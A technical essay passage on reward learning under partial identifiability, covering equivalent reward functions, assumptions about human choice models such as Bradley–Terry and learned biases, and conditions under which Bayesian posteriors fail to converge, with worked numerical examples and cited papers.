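Two sources of evidence together identify more about the reward than either alone if each rules out rewards that the other does not. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities. Adding comparisons to demonstrations may therefore help less than a designer would hope.

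### Two rewards that disagree after training

Suppose the assistant takes over the writing, and 60% of the time the session ends right after the outline. Writing the report directly is still worth 6. Under R, outlining first is now worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6, so the assistant should write directly. Under R′, if an ended session carries no reward of its own, outlining first is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 6.3, so the assistant should outline.

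This is consistent with the theorem about shaping. Full shaping would also subtract 5 when a session ends in the outlined state, which would bring the value of outlining under R′ back to 3.6. But no session ended early during training, so R′ fits the evidence equally well with or without that subtraction.

A Bayesian agent that cannot gather more evidence should act on its mean reward function. If w is its probability for R′, outlining first is worth 3.6 + 2.7w, which exceeds 6 only if w is above 8/9. Nothing the assistant saw in training can have changed the ratio of w to the probability of R, so if R and R′ are its only hypotheses, the designer's prior determines the choice.

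In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the evidence and then act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action whose worst loss, across all the reward functions that fit, is smallest, which requires no prior. If R and R′ are the only candidates, writing directly loses at most 0.3 and outlining loses up to 2.4, so the assistant should write directly. The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how badly the evidence suits the task. If it is too large, the designer needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

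Reward functions that fit the same demonstrations can disagree after a small change in the environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and each is worth 1. Rewards of 101 for X and −99 for Y give the same expected reward, so demonstrations cannot exclude them. If X becomes 1 percentage point more likely, the expected reward stays at 1 under the first reward function but rises to 3 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change at all, any expected reward is possible under some reward function that fits the training evidence. The result concerns rewards that depend on the next state as well as the action. A sensible prior would make the more extreme of these reward functions improbable, but without help from the evidence.

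### A second environment or discount factor

Watching the person in the new setting would distinguish R from R′. With β = 1, the person would outline first in 8% of cases under R and 57% under R′. Watching a less patient person with the same values in the original setting would also distinguish them. With γ = 0.5, outlining first is worth 5 under R and 7 under R′, compared with 6 for writing directly.

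In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove when a second environment or discount factor is enough to determine the whole reward function. They model a person who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how varied they are. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) shows that, with suitable scaling, this model is the same as one from economics in which the person responds to random influences that the observer cannot see.

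Suppose first that the learner watches one person in one environment for so long that it knows their policy π exactly. Cao and colleagues show that for any function v of the state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy. T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states, and v(s) turns out to be the total value of being in state s. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, and v accounts for the other 10.

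A second person with the same reward function gives a second formula for f. Setting the two formulas equal produces one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknown values for each state. These equations determine f up to an added constant if the two environments are what Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. That means that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

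can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is constant, where the tildes mark the second environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive reading: identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can yield the same new reward function.

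Besides two sets of data, the theorem requires that both people have the same reward function and choose according to the model, and that the observer know λ, both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues add that if the equations only just have a unique solution, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates the condition as a rank test that a designer can run on a computer. With |S| states, the matrix of coefficients in the linear equations must have rank 2|S| − 1. If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, must have rank |S| − 1. Actions must therefore differ enough in where they lead. If a person's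 actions don't affect the future, observing a more patient person adds no information about the reward.

Rolland and colleagues also found a case in which no number of people or environments is enough to identify the reward. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. Adding any function of the weather to the reward leaves everyone's choices the same. A learner can find out that someone prefers walking when it is sunny and staying in when it rains, but not whether they would like more sunny days. This is harmless as long as the agent cannot change the weather either. The same reasoning applies to anything the observed people could not affect, which can include other people's welfare. An agent with more power may well face decisions about such things.

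An agent can sometimes act well in a new environment without knowing the full reward function. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments (with linearly independent transition matrices) can guarantee good behaviour in another environment even when the reward remains partly ambiguous.

Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, an approach that Kang traces to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. The formula for f then has only one solution for v, which removes the ambiguity. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the learner will still find a unique reward function that fits the evidence perfectly.

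### The posterior inside an equivalence class

Two reward functions in the same equivalence class keep their prior ratio of probabilities however much evidence arrives, as the dislikes of length and padding did. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) proves that, in its setting, the total probability of the wrong hypotheses shrinks exponentially if the hypotheses make distinguishable predictions and the learner asks enough suitable questions. If two hypotheses predict the same feedback to every question, the learner cannot use feedback to separate them, even when the hypothesis space includes both.

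With continuous quantities, the prior's influence is harder to notice. Suppose an assistant's short answers are always free of jargon and its long ones never are. Let a be the value a user places on brevity and b the value they place on plain language. The user's picks reveal only the sum, and after a very long run the assistant knows that a + b = 2. If its priors for a and b are independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variances A and B, its posterior for a has

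mean = 2A / (A + B) and variance = AB / (A + B).

If both prior variances are 1, the mean of a converges to 1 and its variance to 0.5. If b's prior variance is 4 instead, the mean of a converges to 0.4 and its variance to 0.8. The assistant attributes more of the total to b because the prior allowed b to vary more. Further picks of the same kind would change neither result, but a short answer full of jargon might, if the assistant is still looking for evidence.

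Suppose an assistant can now produce such an answer, and the alternative is worth 0.7 to the user. An assistant with the first prior values the brief answer at 1 and recommends it, while one with the second prior values it at 0.4 and rejects it. This happens even though both have seen the same evidence and agree about everything the user has done.

The posterior can even be narrow. If the designer was nearly sure that users do not care about jargon, and gave b a prior variance of 0.01, the posterior mean of a is 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The assistant appears to have learned the value of brevity precisely, but the user's picks only showed that a and b total about 2. How that total divides between them comes almost entirely from the designer's assumption.

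### Two moral theories

The same test applies when the hypotheses are moral theories and the evidence is people's judgements about cases. Suppose one theory values the total wellbeing of a population and another values its average wellbeing. If every case involves the same 100 people, the average is always the total divided by 100. With the total measured in units of 100, the theories assign the same reward to every option, so they give the same likelihood to every judgement. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for the two theories will still have them after any number of such cases.

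Now the agent has to advise on whether to add 50 people with a wellbeing of 4 each to a population of 100 with a wellbeing of 10 each. Total wellbeing would rise from 1,000 to 1,200, so the first theory's reward would go from 10 to 12. Average wellbeing, which is the second theory's reward, would fall from 10 to 8. If the theories are equally probable, the mean reward is 10 whether or not the agent recommends adding them. Moving one percentage point of prior probability to the first theory would favor adding them, and moving it to the second would favor not adding them.

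If the agent never makes decisions that affect how many people exist, it can safely leave this question open. It could also leave open the choice between two theories that recommend the same action in every possible case for different reasons. If its decisions do affect how many people exist, someone has to ask people about populations of different sizes. Their answers could distinguish the total theory from the average theory, but not two theories that differ only on cases nobody has thought to ask about. An agent with new abilities may be the first to face such a case.

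## Deciding whether to assume or learn how people choose

The identifiability results so far took the human model as known, but in practice the designer has to either assume one or learn it. Assuming a fixed model, such as Bradley–Terry with β = 1, risks choosing the wrong one. To learn the model, the designer can include several in the hypothesis space and let the learner infer the right one along with the reward function. This is less likely to exclude the true model, but many combinations of human model and reward function may then fit the same behaviour, and more of that behaviour will not distinguish them.

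### One choice rate, many explanations

Suppose a user picks answer A over answer B 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this whenever β times A's reward minus B's reward is 1. The user may have β = 1 and value A by 1 more than B, or have β = 2 and value A by only 0.5 more. If the designer allows a negative β, which describes someone who tends to pick what they value less, then β = −1 and a difference of −1 fit equally well, and under that hypothesis the user prefers B. As with the dislikes of length and padding, the three hypotheses predict the same choices, so the ratios between their probabilities remain the same as in the prior.

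*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the intuition for the first two: an observer cannot distinguish a highly rational player with little at stake from an erratic one with a lot at stake. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds a third unknown, a default η, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first:

log odds of picking A = η + β × (r_A − r_B)

A user with η = 1 who ignores the answers (β = 0) also picks A 73% of the time. If every pair of answers can have its own default, any reward function fits the data. Xing worries most about an even split, which may mean that two answers are equally good or that one has a serious flaw few people notice.

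Even when η = 0 and β is positive, the reward difference stays uncertain. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln β + ln(difference) = 0, which has the same form as the earlier example of brevity and plain language. If both logarithms have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior standard deviation of ln(difference) settles at 0.71. The assistant remains unsure of the difference by a factor of about two in either direction, however many picks it sees.

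This does no harm if the assistant serves one person and β is the same for all of that person's choices, because rescaling every reward leaves the best option unchanged. It matters when the assistant weighs one person's rewards against another's. Suppose a second user picks B over A 73% of the time. If the first user has β = 2 and the second has β = 1, giving both users B produces more total reward than giving both A, and swapping the two values of β reverses the result.

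Researchers who estimate β usually fix the scale of the rewards by convention. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate the rewards together with a β between −1 and 1 for each paid rater, and rescale the rewards to a standard size after each round of fitting. This is enough to rank answers, but it adds no information about how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another.

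In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove that if several experts share a reward function and their comparisons overlap enough, the data determine everything except an added constant, a scale and one overall sign. Their method starts by trusting all the experts equally, so the majority decides the sign. In simulations, it found the right sign in all 200 runs when three experts were reliable and one tended to prefer the worse option, but never when those numbers were reversed. The learner cannot tell from the comparisons alone which of these groups it has, so a convention such as starting with equal trust cannot settle the sign.

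### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The ambiguity is much worse if the human model can be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows π completely, so watching the person for longer cannot reduce the ambiguity.

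Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The agent also has no policy that guarantees a low loss, because Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown that for every policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and one might hope that a prior favouring simple explanations would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three degenerate pairs, all compatible with π:

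- The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person never makes a mistake.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person always does the worst possible thing.

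These pairs are simple because a little code added to the shortest program for the true pair can produce them. The added code applies the planner to the reward function, which gives π, and then builds a degenerate pair from π. The degenerate pair's shortest program is therefore at most a constant c longer than the true pair's, and it could be much shorter.

A similar step reverses the person's values by replacing R with −R and p with a planner that flips the sign of its input before planning. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the complexity changes by at most c. This extends the β = −1 hypothesis to behaviour of any kind.

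The effect on a posterior depends on c. Suppose the prior gives each pair a probability proportional to 2^(−complexity), with complexity measured in bits. If c is 10 bits, the proof guarantees only that a degenerate pair has at least about a thousandth of the true pair's probability. Evidence will never change that ratio, because both pairs fit π perfectly. The proof therefore shows only that simplicity doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, not that it favours them.

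The stronger claim requires the true pair to be much more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. If the true pair needed 100 more bits, its prior probability would be about 10³⁰ times lower than theirs. In support of the conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the true pair has to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements about what counts as irrational differ between cultures, and that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. These are good reasons to expect the true pair to need a long program, but they don't establish its length.

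### What the theorem assumes

The simplicity argument requires a programming language in which the steps above are short. A designer could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but only if they already knew the true pair. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the problem remains when complexity is measured by running time as well as length.

The theorem also allows the planner to be any function, so its behavior in one environment can be unrelated to its behavior in another. A second environment therefore doesn't help identify the reward here, although it can when the human model is known.

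It also counts only behaviour as evidence. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Opposite rewards could therefore explain the same call. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided they knew what each part of it represented.

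Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. They note that people infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The theorem rules out learning without assumptions, but it does not establish how few are enough.

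### Listing particular biases

One approach is to allow a short list of biases and infer which ones a person has. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for a simulated person looking for a meal in a small town. The person may have false beliefs about which places are open, and may discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, so that a doughnut shop is most tempting up close. A naive person takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes the doughnut shop and eats there instead, while a sophisticated person foresees this and takes a longer route. The learner starts with uniform priors over bounded ranges and jointly infers the person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error.

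In one test, the person ate at the doughnut shop on two of three trips and took the long way round to the café on the third. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and could explain the third trip only as chance.

There was no true answer to check this against, so Evans and colleagues asked 50 people, of whom 27 (54%) also thought that the person preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to be strong evidence. Stronger support comes from a test in which people wrote their own explanations of a single trip, with 31 people explaining the naive route and 40 the sophisticated one. For both routes, the people and the learner agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, which included false beliefs as well as temptation.

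The theorem does not apply to this learner because its list contains no degenerate planners. The designer's judgement about which mistakes people make rules out planners that behaviour alone cannot rule out. If a bias is missing from the list, the learner will attribute its effects to noise or to a preference.

### Learning the planner from demonstrations

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how demonstrators choose instead of assuming it. They represented the planner by a neural network and trained it on 8,000 demonstrations in random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. There were twelve simulated demonstrators: one optimal, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. They then planned optimally for the inferred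 reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

| How the learner obtained its planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumed a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it jointly with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
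| Learned it jointly with the rewards, from a random start | 2.6% |

The first four rows favour learning. In the last row, nothing tied the planner to sensible behaviour and the inferred rewards were almost worthless, which is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann would predict. Yet this learner predicted actions best. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions in grids with the same rewards but new walls, compared with 64% for the learner that started from an optimal planner. A designer who chose between human models by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one whose inferred rewards were least accurate.

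Starting with a model of people as optimal helps because training stops at a good fit near its starting point. This start acts as an assumption that people are nearly rational, although the likelihood doesn't include it. The equal trust at the start of Hosseini and colleagues' method plays a similar role.

Flexibility also reduced performance when the demonstrator was optimal. The learned planners earned about 87% of the maximum, while an exact planning algorithm in place of the network earned 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. But the exact algorithm did so well because its assumption of an optimal demonstrator was correct. With a noisily rational demonstrator, it earned only 8.7%. Better networks should reduce the approximation loss, but they won't resolve the ambiguity in the last row of the table. Each of the twelve demonstrators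 also planned the same way in every grid, whereas real people may have different biases in different tasks.

### Evidence about how people choose

Researchers can calibrate β using tasks with known rewards. Suppose one of two answers earns the user a payment worth 1, and the user picks it 88% of the time. Then β is 2, and the 73% preference for A over B corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.5. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) generalises this idea, using behaviour on tasks with known rewards either to fit a human model or to learn how to infer rewards directly from behaviour.

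Calibration helps only if β carries over from the known task to the unknown one. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known and β could be estimated for each person. It ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, the lowest β implies a difference of 2.2 between the options and the highest implies 0.37. A designer would therefore have to calibrate each person separately, and even then the same person may be less attentive to a subtle flaw than to a payment.

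How long people take to choose is also evidence. In a drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy impressions, which drift toward the better option at a rate equal to the reward difference Δ, and decides when the total reaches a barrier at +a or −a. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with β = 2a. The average decision time is (a/Δ) × tanh(aΔ). A user with β = 1 and a difference of 1 takes 0.23 time units on average, and one with β = 2 and a difference of 0.5 takes 0.92. Both pick the better option 73% of the time, but the second takes four times as long. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone cannot always reveal the reward parameters of a new kind of user, and uses response times to overcome this.

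Response times determine the scale of rewards only if everyone's impressions are equally noisy, because doubling the noise, the barrier and the reward difference together would change neither the choices nor the times. In the bar experiment, average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for a choice. Even 0.035 bits is very little, and results from judging angles may not carry over to judging essays.

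Ratings of single answers can also help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward and a standard deviation, but comparisons alone cannot determine their shared scale. Also asking people whether an answer clears each of two fixed thresholds identifies both quantities, if they apply the thresholds consistently.

Detecting some biases requires an experiment. Suppose a user is learning by trial which of two methods works better, but mistakes 10% of successes for failures and 30% of failures for successes. If the methods actually succeed 80% and 50% of the time, they will seem to the user to succeed 78% and 60% of the time. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that an observer who sees only the user's actions can never distinguish this user from an unbiased one whose methods actually succeed 78% and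 60% of the time.

A user with confirmation bias discounts failures of a method they already trust. Biechy and colleagues prove that if this trust is strong enough, an assistant can expose the bias with any desired reliability by making the method fail a finite number of times in a row, because an unbiased user would give up on it. The test can be useless against a fixed misperception like the one above, and few users would want an assistant to fail on purpose.

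### How much to assume

Assuming part of the human model rather than learning it is reasonable where an error would do no harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that the exponential model is robust to any error in β, but that no human model invariant to potential shaping is robust to even a small error in the discount factor. A designer serving one person can therefore set β to 1 and focus on learning that person's discount factor.

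A known bias is also worth including in the model because it can make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing between two rewards beside a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, which reveals nothing about their values, but an optimist takes the risk, and their choice shows which reward is larger.

Learning the human model makes most sense when the designer has tasks with known rewards, as in Shah and colleagues' best result. Without such tasks, a weak assumption may still be enough for the decision at hand. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who is still finding out which films they like. If the designer assumes only that the user's average shortfall from the best choice goes to zero, the assistant can learn to recommend the best film.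 It can't learn how much better that film is, because a user who chose the best film from the start would satisfy the assumption and reveal nothing about the others. If the designer assumes instead that the user's choices converge to the exponential model with a known β, the assistant can also learn the differences in reward from how often the user chooses each film.

For most reward learners, a partly constrained model seems the best choice. The most important constraint is a positive β, because if β can be negative, the opposite of every preference fits equally well. But even this constraint can fail for particular choices. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A learner that requires a positive β for each cigarette, with no room for temptation, will conclude that the person wants to smoke. It would be safer to assume that people mostly choose what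 they value and to allow named exceptions. The designer can then compare what the agent would do under each combination of human model and reward function that still fits, and gather calibration data or response times only where the recommended actions differ.

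## Choosing a prior that evidence can correct

After choosing which reward functions and human models to consider, the designer has to assign them prior probabilities. If the list is finite and includes a truth that the evidence can identify, the posterior will eventually concentrate on that truth under any prior that gives it a positive probability. In an infinite space, a prior that seems to leave every possibility open can still lead the posterior to a wrong answer.

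### Very small and zero probabilities

Suppose the assistant gives the 70% hypothesis a prior probability of one in a trillion and the 40% hypothesis the rest. If the user picks the short answer 70% of the time, evidence for the 70% hypothesis grows by 0.184 nats per pick on average. Odds of a trillion to one amount to 27.6 nats, so the two hypotheses become equally probable after about 150 picks. Making the prior a thousand times smaller would add only about 38 picks.

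No number of picks can overcome a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Designers rarely assign a zero on purpose, but they can easily do it by accident. Limiting a feature's weight to between −1 and 1 gives probability zero to a user whose weight is 2. Requiring positive weights excludes anyone who dislikes the feature, and representing the prior by 1,000 sampled reward functions excludes every other reward function. Rounding can also produce a zero. If a program stores probabilities as double-precision numbers, the probability of a rival that loses 0.184 nats per pick becomes exactly zero after about 4,000 picks, and the program can't raise it again if the user's tastes change.

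A continuous prior gives every individual hypothesis probability zero, so the requirement is that the true hypothesis be in the prior's support, meaning that every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. Freedman proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that when independent observations can take only finitely many values, the posterior is consistent for exactly the hypotheses in the prior's support. This result covers a user who answers the same question repeatedly, and a flat prior over percentages meets the requirement because its support includes every percentage. But an assistant that keeps meeting new prompts has to learn an unlimited number of reward values, and Freedman also showed that support is not enough when there are infinitely many possible observations.

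### A prior that covers the truth and misses it

If the list of hypotheses is finite, each rival's probability falls to zero, so their total does too. But an infinite list may always contain some rivals whose probabilities have not yet begun to fall. And if the truth has zero prior probability, the learner has to rely on nearby hypotheses, which may fit the evidence worse than they appear to.

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe one of Freedman's examples, in which the observations are whole numbers from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution, but the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

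A simplified version shows how this can happen. An assistant redrafts a document until the user accepts it, and records how many drafts each job takes. The true probability that the user accepts any given draft is 1/4. Under hypothesis Q, this probability is 3/4. For each positive whole number m, there is also a hypothesis P_m, which is the true distribution of draft counts cut off after m drafts and rescaled to sum to one. When m is large, P_m is very close to the true distribution.

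The designer gives half the prior to Q and spreads the other half over the P_m, with weights proportional to exp(−2^m). The truth's log-likelihood advantage over Q is 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.2 nats per job, or 220 nats after 100 jobs. But the longest of 100 jobs typically takes about 18 drafts, which eliminates every P_m with m below 18. The prior weight of P_18 is about exp(−262,000), so the posterior goes almost entirely to Q. More jobs make this worse, because the evidence against Q grows in proportion to the number of jobs n, while the prior's penalty on the surviving hypotheses grows roughly as n^2.4.

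If the weights are proportional to 2^(−m) instead, the penalty after 100 jobs is only about 12 nats. The posterior then shifts from Q to larger and larger values of m, approaching the truth. The two priors have the same support and differ only in how fast their weights decline.

Freedman's explanation was that a learner observes only finitely many outcomes but must draw conclusions about all possible ones, so a strong prior opinion about the rare ones can be disastrous. One remedy is a stick-breaking prior, which gives a random share of the total probability to one draft, a random share of the remainder to two drafts, and so on. If the shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior is consistent whatever the true distribution. Diaconis and Freedman add that a prior of this general kind can approximate any prior, so a designer can keep firm opinions about common outcomes.

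Doob's theorem still holds in the drafting example. If Q or any particular P_m is true, the posterior will concentrate on it, and together these hypotheses have prior probability one. The actual distribution, which has no upper limit on drafts, is the limit of the P_m but is not itself one of these hypotheses, so it belongs to the exceptional set of prior probability zero that the theorem allows.

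### Schwartz's two conditions

Schwartz's theorem, unlike Doob's, guarantees consistency at a particular truth. In the modern form given by Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, the observations are independent draws from a true distribution P₀. The posterior probability of a neighbourhood U of P₀ approaches one, with probability one under P₀, if:

- for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses P for which the KL divergence of P from P₀ is below ε; and
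- there are tests that distinguish P₀ from all the hypotheses outside U, with error probabilities that go to zero uniformly as the data grow.

A truth that meets the first condition is in the KL support of the prior.

The proof in *On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) compares the average likelihood of hypotheses close to the truth with that of distant hypotheses, both relative to the likelihood of the truth. The first condition ensures that the average over close hypotheses shrinks no faster than about exp(−nε) after n observations. For the distant hypotheses, Schwartz divides the data into blocks, applies the test to each block and averages the results. The error probability then falls exponentially, so the average likelihood of the distant hypotheses shrinks at least as fast as exp(−nr) for some positive r. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, it can be set below r, so the posterior probability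 of the distant hypotheses goes to zero.

For a reward learner, the first condition is that, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of reward functions that predict choices less than ε nats per choice worse than the true reward function does. The Bradley–Terry model makes this fairly easy. Suppose β is 1 and a reward function is within δ of the truth for every answer. The difference in reward between any two answers is then off by at most 2δ, and the loss is at most δ²/2 nats per choice, or 0.005 when δ is 0.1. A prior therefore meets the condition if it gives positive probability to such reward functions for every δ > 0. If the human model allowed no mistakes, a reward function that ordered a single pair wrongly could have infinite loss, however small its error in reward.

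The second condition is stronger than identifiability, which compares hypotheses two at a time. For example, each reward function in a sequence might be badly wrong about just one kind of prompt, with the prompts getting rarer along the sequence. Enough picks can reveal the error in any one of these functions, but no fixed number can reveal the errors in all of them. The designer can avoid this problem by measuring closeness as the average error over the prompts users ask, but this gives up any guarantee about the rarest prompts.

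The first condition can fail even when there is only one unknown number. In an example of Schwartz's, the observations are uniform between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis with parameter θ gives outcomes below θ almost no probability. As θ goes to zero, the hypotheses approach the truth, in that no event's probability is off by more than 2θ. But a fraction θ of the observations fall below θ, and each adds about 1/θ nats to the loss, so the loss stays near one nat per observation. It is 0.99 nats at θ = 0.01 and only 0.74 at θ = 0.2, which is further from the truth. A prior that falls steeply enough near θ = 0 does not lead to the truth here, but a flat prior does, even though it doesn't meet the first condition. Schwartz's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn gives another example, in which the unknown is the location of an interval.

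### Priors that statisticians have proposed

Diaconis and Freedman's best-known example starts from a prior that the statistician Siddhartha Dalal had suggested for practical use. Suppose an assistant estimates a user's ideal answer length from a series of requests, each of which equals the ideal plus an error. It knows only that the errors are symmetric around zero. It puts a normal prior on the ideal length and a symmetrised Dirichlet process prior on the distribution of the errors. A Dirichlet process is a standard prior over probability distributions, built around a guess, here a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every symmetric error distribution.

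As long as no two requests are the same, the posterior for the ideal length can behave almost as if the errors were known to be Cauchy. It then concentrates on the values of θ that minimise the average of ln(1 + (x − θ)²), where x is a request. If lengths are measured from the true ideal, in hundreds of words, and the requests cluster near −2 and +2, this average is about ln 5 at the true ideal and ln 4 at ±√3. Each request therefore lowers the log odds of the true ideal relative to ±√3 by about 0.22 nats on average, and after 100 requests the odds against it are about five billion to one.

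As more requests come in, the assistant's estimate keeps switching between about 173 words too long and about 173 words too short. Averaging the requests would have given the right answer. In the full proof, the error distribution is a smooth curve with three peaks, the tallest at zero. If the curve instead rises to a single peak in a sufficiently regular way, the Bayesian estimate is consistent.

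*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a mistake that is easier to make. Suppose an assistant is learning the distribution of users' response times with a Dirichlet process prior centered on a guess H. A concentration parameter, α, sets how many observations the guess is worth. Since the designer does not know how far to trust the guess, putting a prior on α and inferring it from the data seems sensible.

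But a Dirichlet process produces only discrete distributions, so the model expects some response times to repeat exactly. Times measured on a continuous scale never do. The learner can explain this only by a large α, and a large α means trusting H. Linero proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the prior on α:

| Prior on α | Where the posterior converges |
|---|---|
| Half-normal (light tail) | The true distribution |
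| Exponential with mean 1 | 68% the true distribution, 32% H |
| Exponential with mean 10 | 34% the true distribution, 66% H |
| Half-Cauchy (heavy tail) | H |

A designer might well choose the half-Cauchy prior to express ignorance, but would then learn nothing from any amount of data. All four priors have full support when H does. Schwartz's theorem does not apply, because every discrete distribution is infinitely far from a continuous one in KL divergence. Linero suggests instead choosing α by how well the model predicts held-out data.

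### Are the failures contrived or negligible?

Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians usually reacted to Freedman's first examples by saying, "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." The objection had some merit. As Kleijn notes, building the first of those priors requires knowing the truth that it will miss, and the same is true of the drafting example. Freedman answered in 1965 by proving that, when observations can take infinitely many values, the pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre (topologically negligible) set. This result is weak evidence about practice, for the same reasons that topology was a poor guide in Belot's argument, and Kleijn reads it as showing only that Doob's theorem lacks a condition that Schwartz's includes.

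The practical cases are harder to dismiss as contrived. Dalal proposed the location prior seriously, and Linero found a more complicated version of the response-time mistake while reviewing a paper. *Consistency of Bayes estimators of a binary regression function* calls Freedman's example "neither pathological nor rare". The objection that such examples are contrived seems fair for models with a few well-behaved parameters, but not for flexible ones.

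The other common reply is that the exceptional set has prior probability zero. This is true, but which sets have probability zero depends on the prior, as with Huttegger's reply to Belot. Take a reward function with an endless list of features, whose weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. By the law of large numbers, the agent is certain in advance that the squared weights average 1 in the long run. The prior therefore gives probability zero to anyone who cares about only finitely many features and to anyone whose weights are typically half as large, though neither would be a strange person. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) notes more generally that high-dimensional spaces have no natural equivalent of volume, and that natural-looking priors can have surprisingly large sets of probability zero. An agent may still be able to learn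 a truth that has prior probability zero, but calling the set negligible gives no assurance of this.

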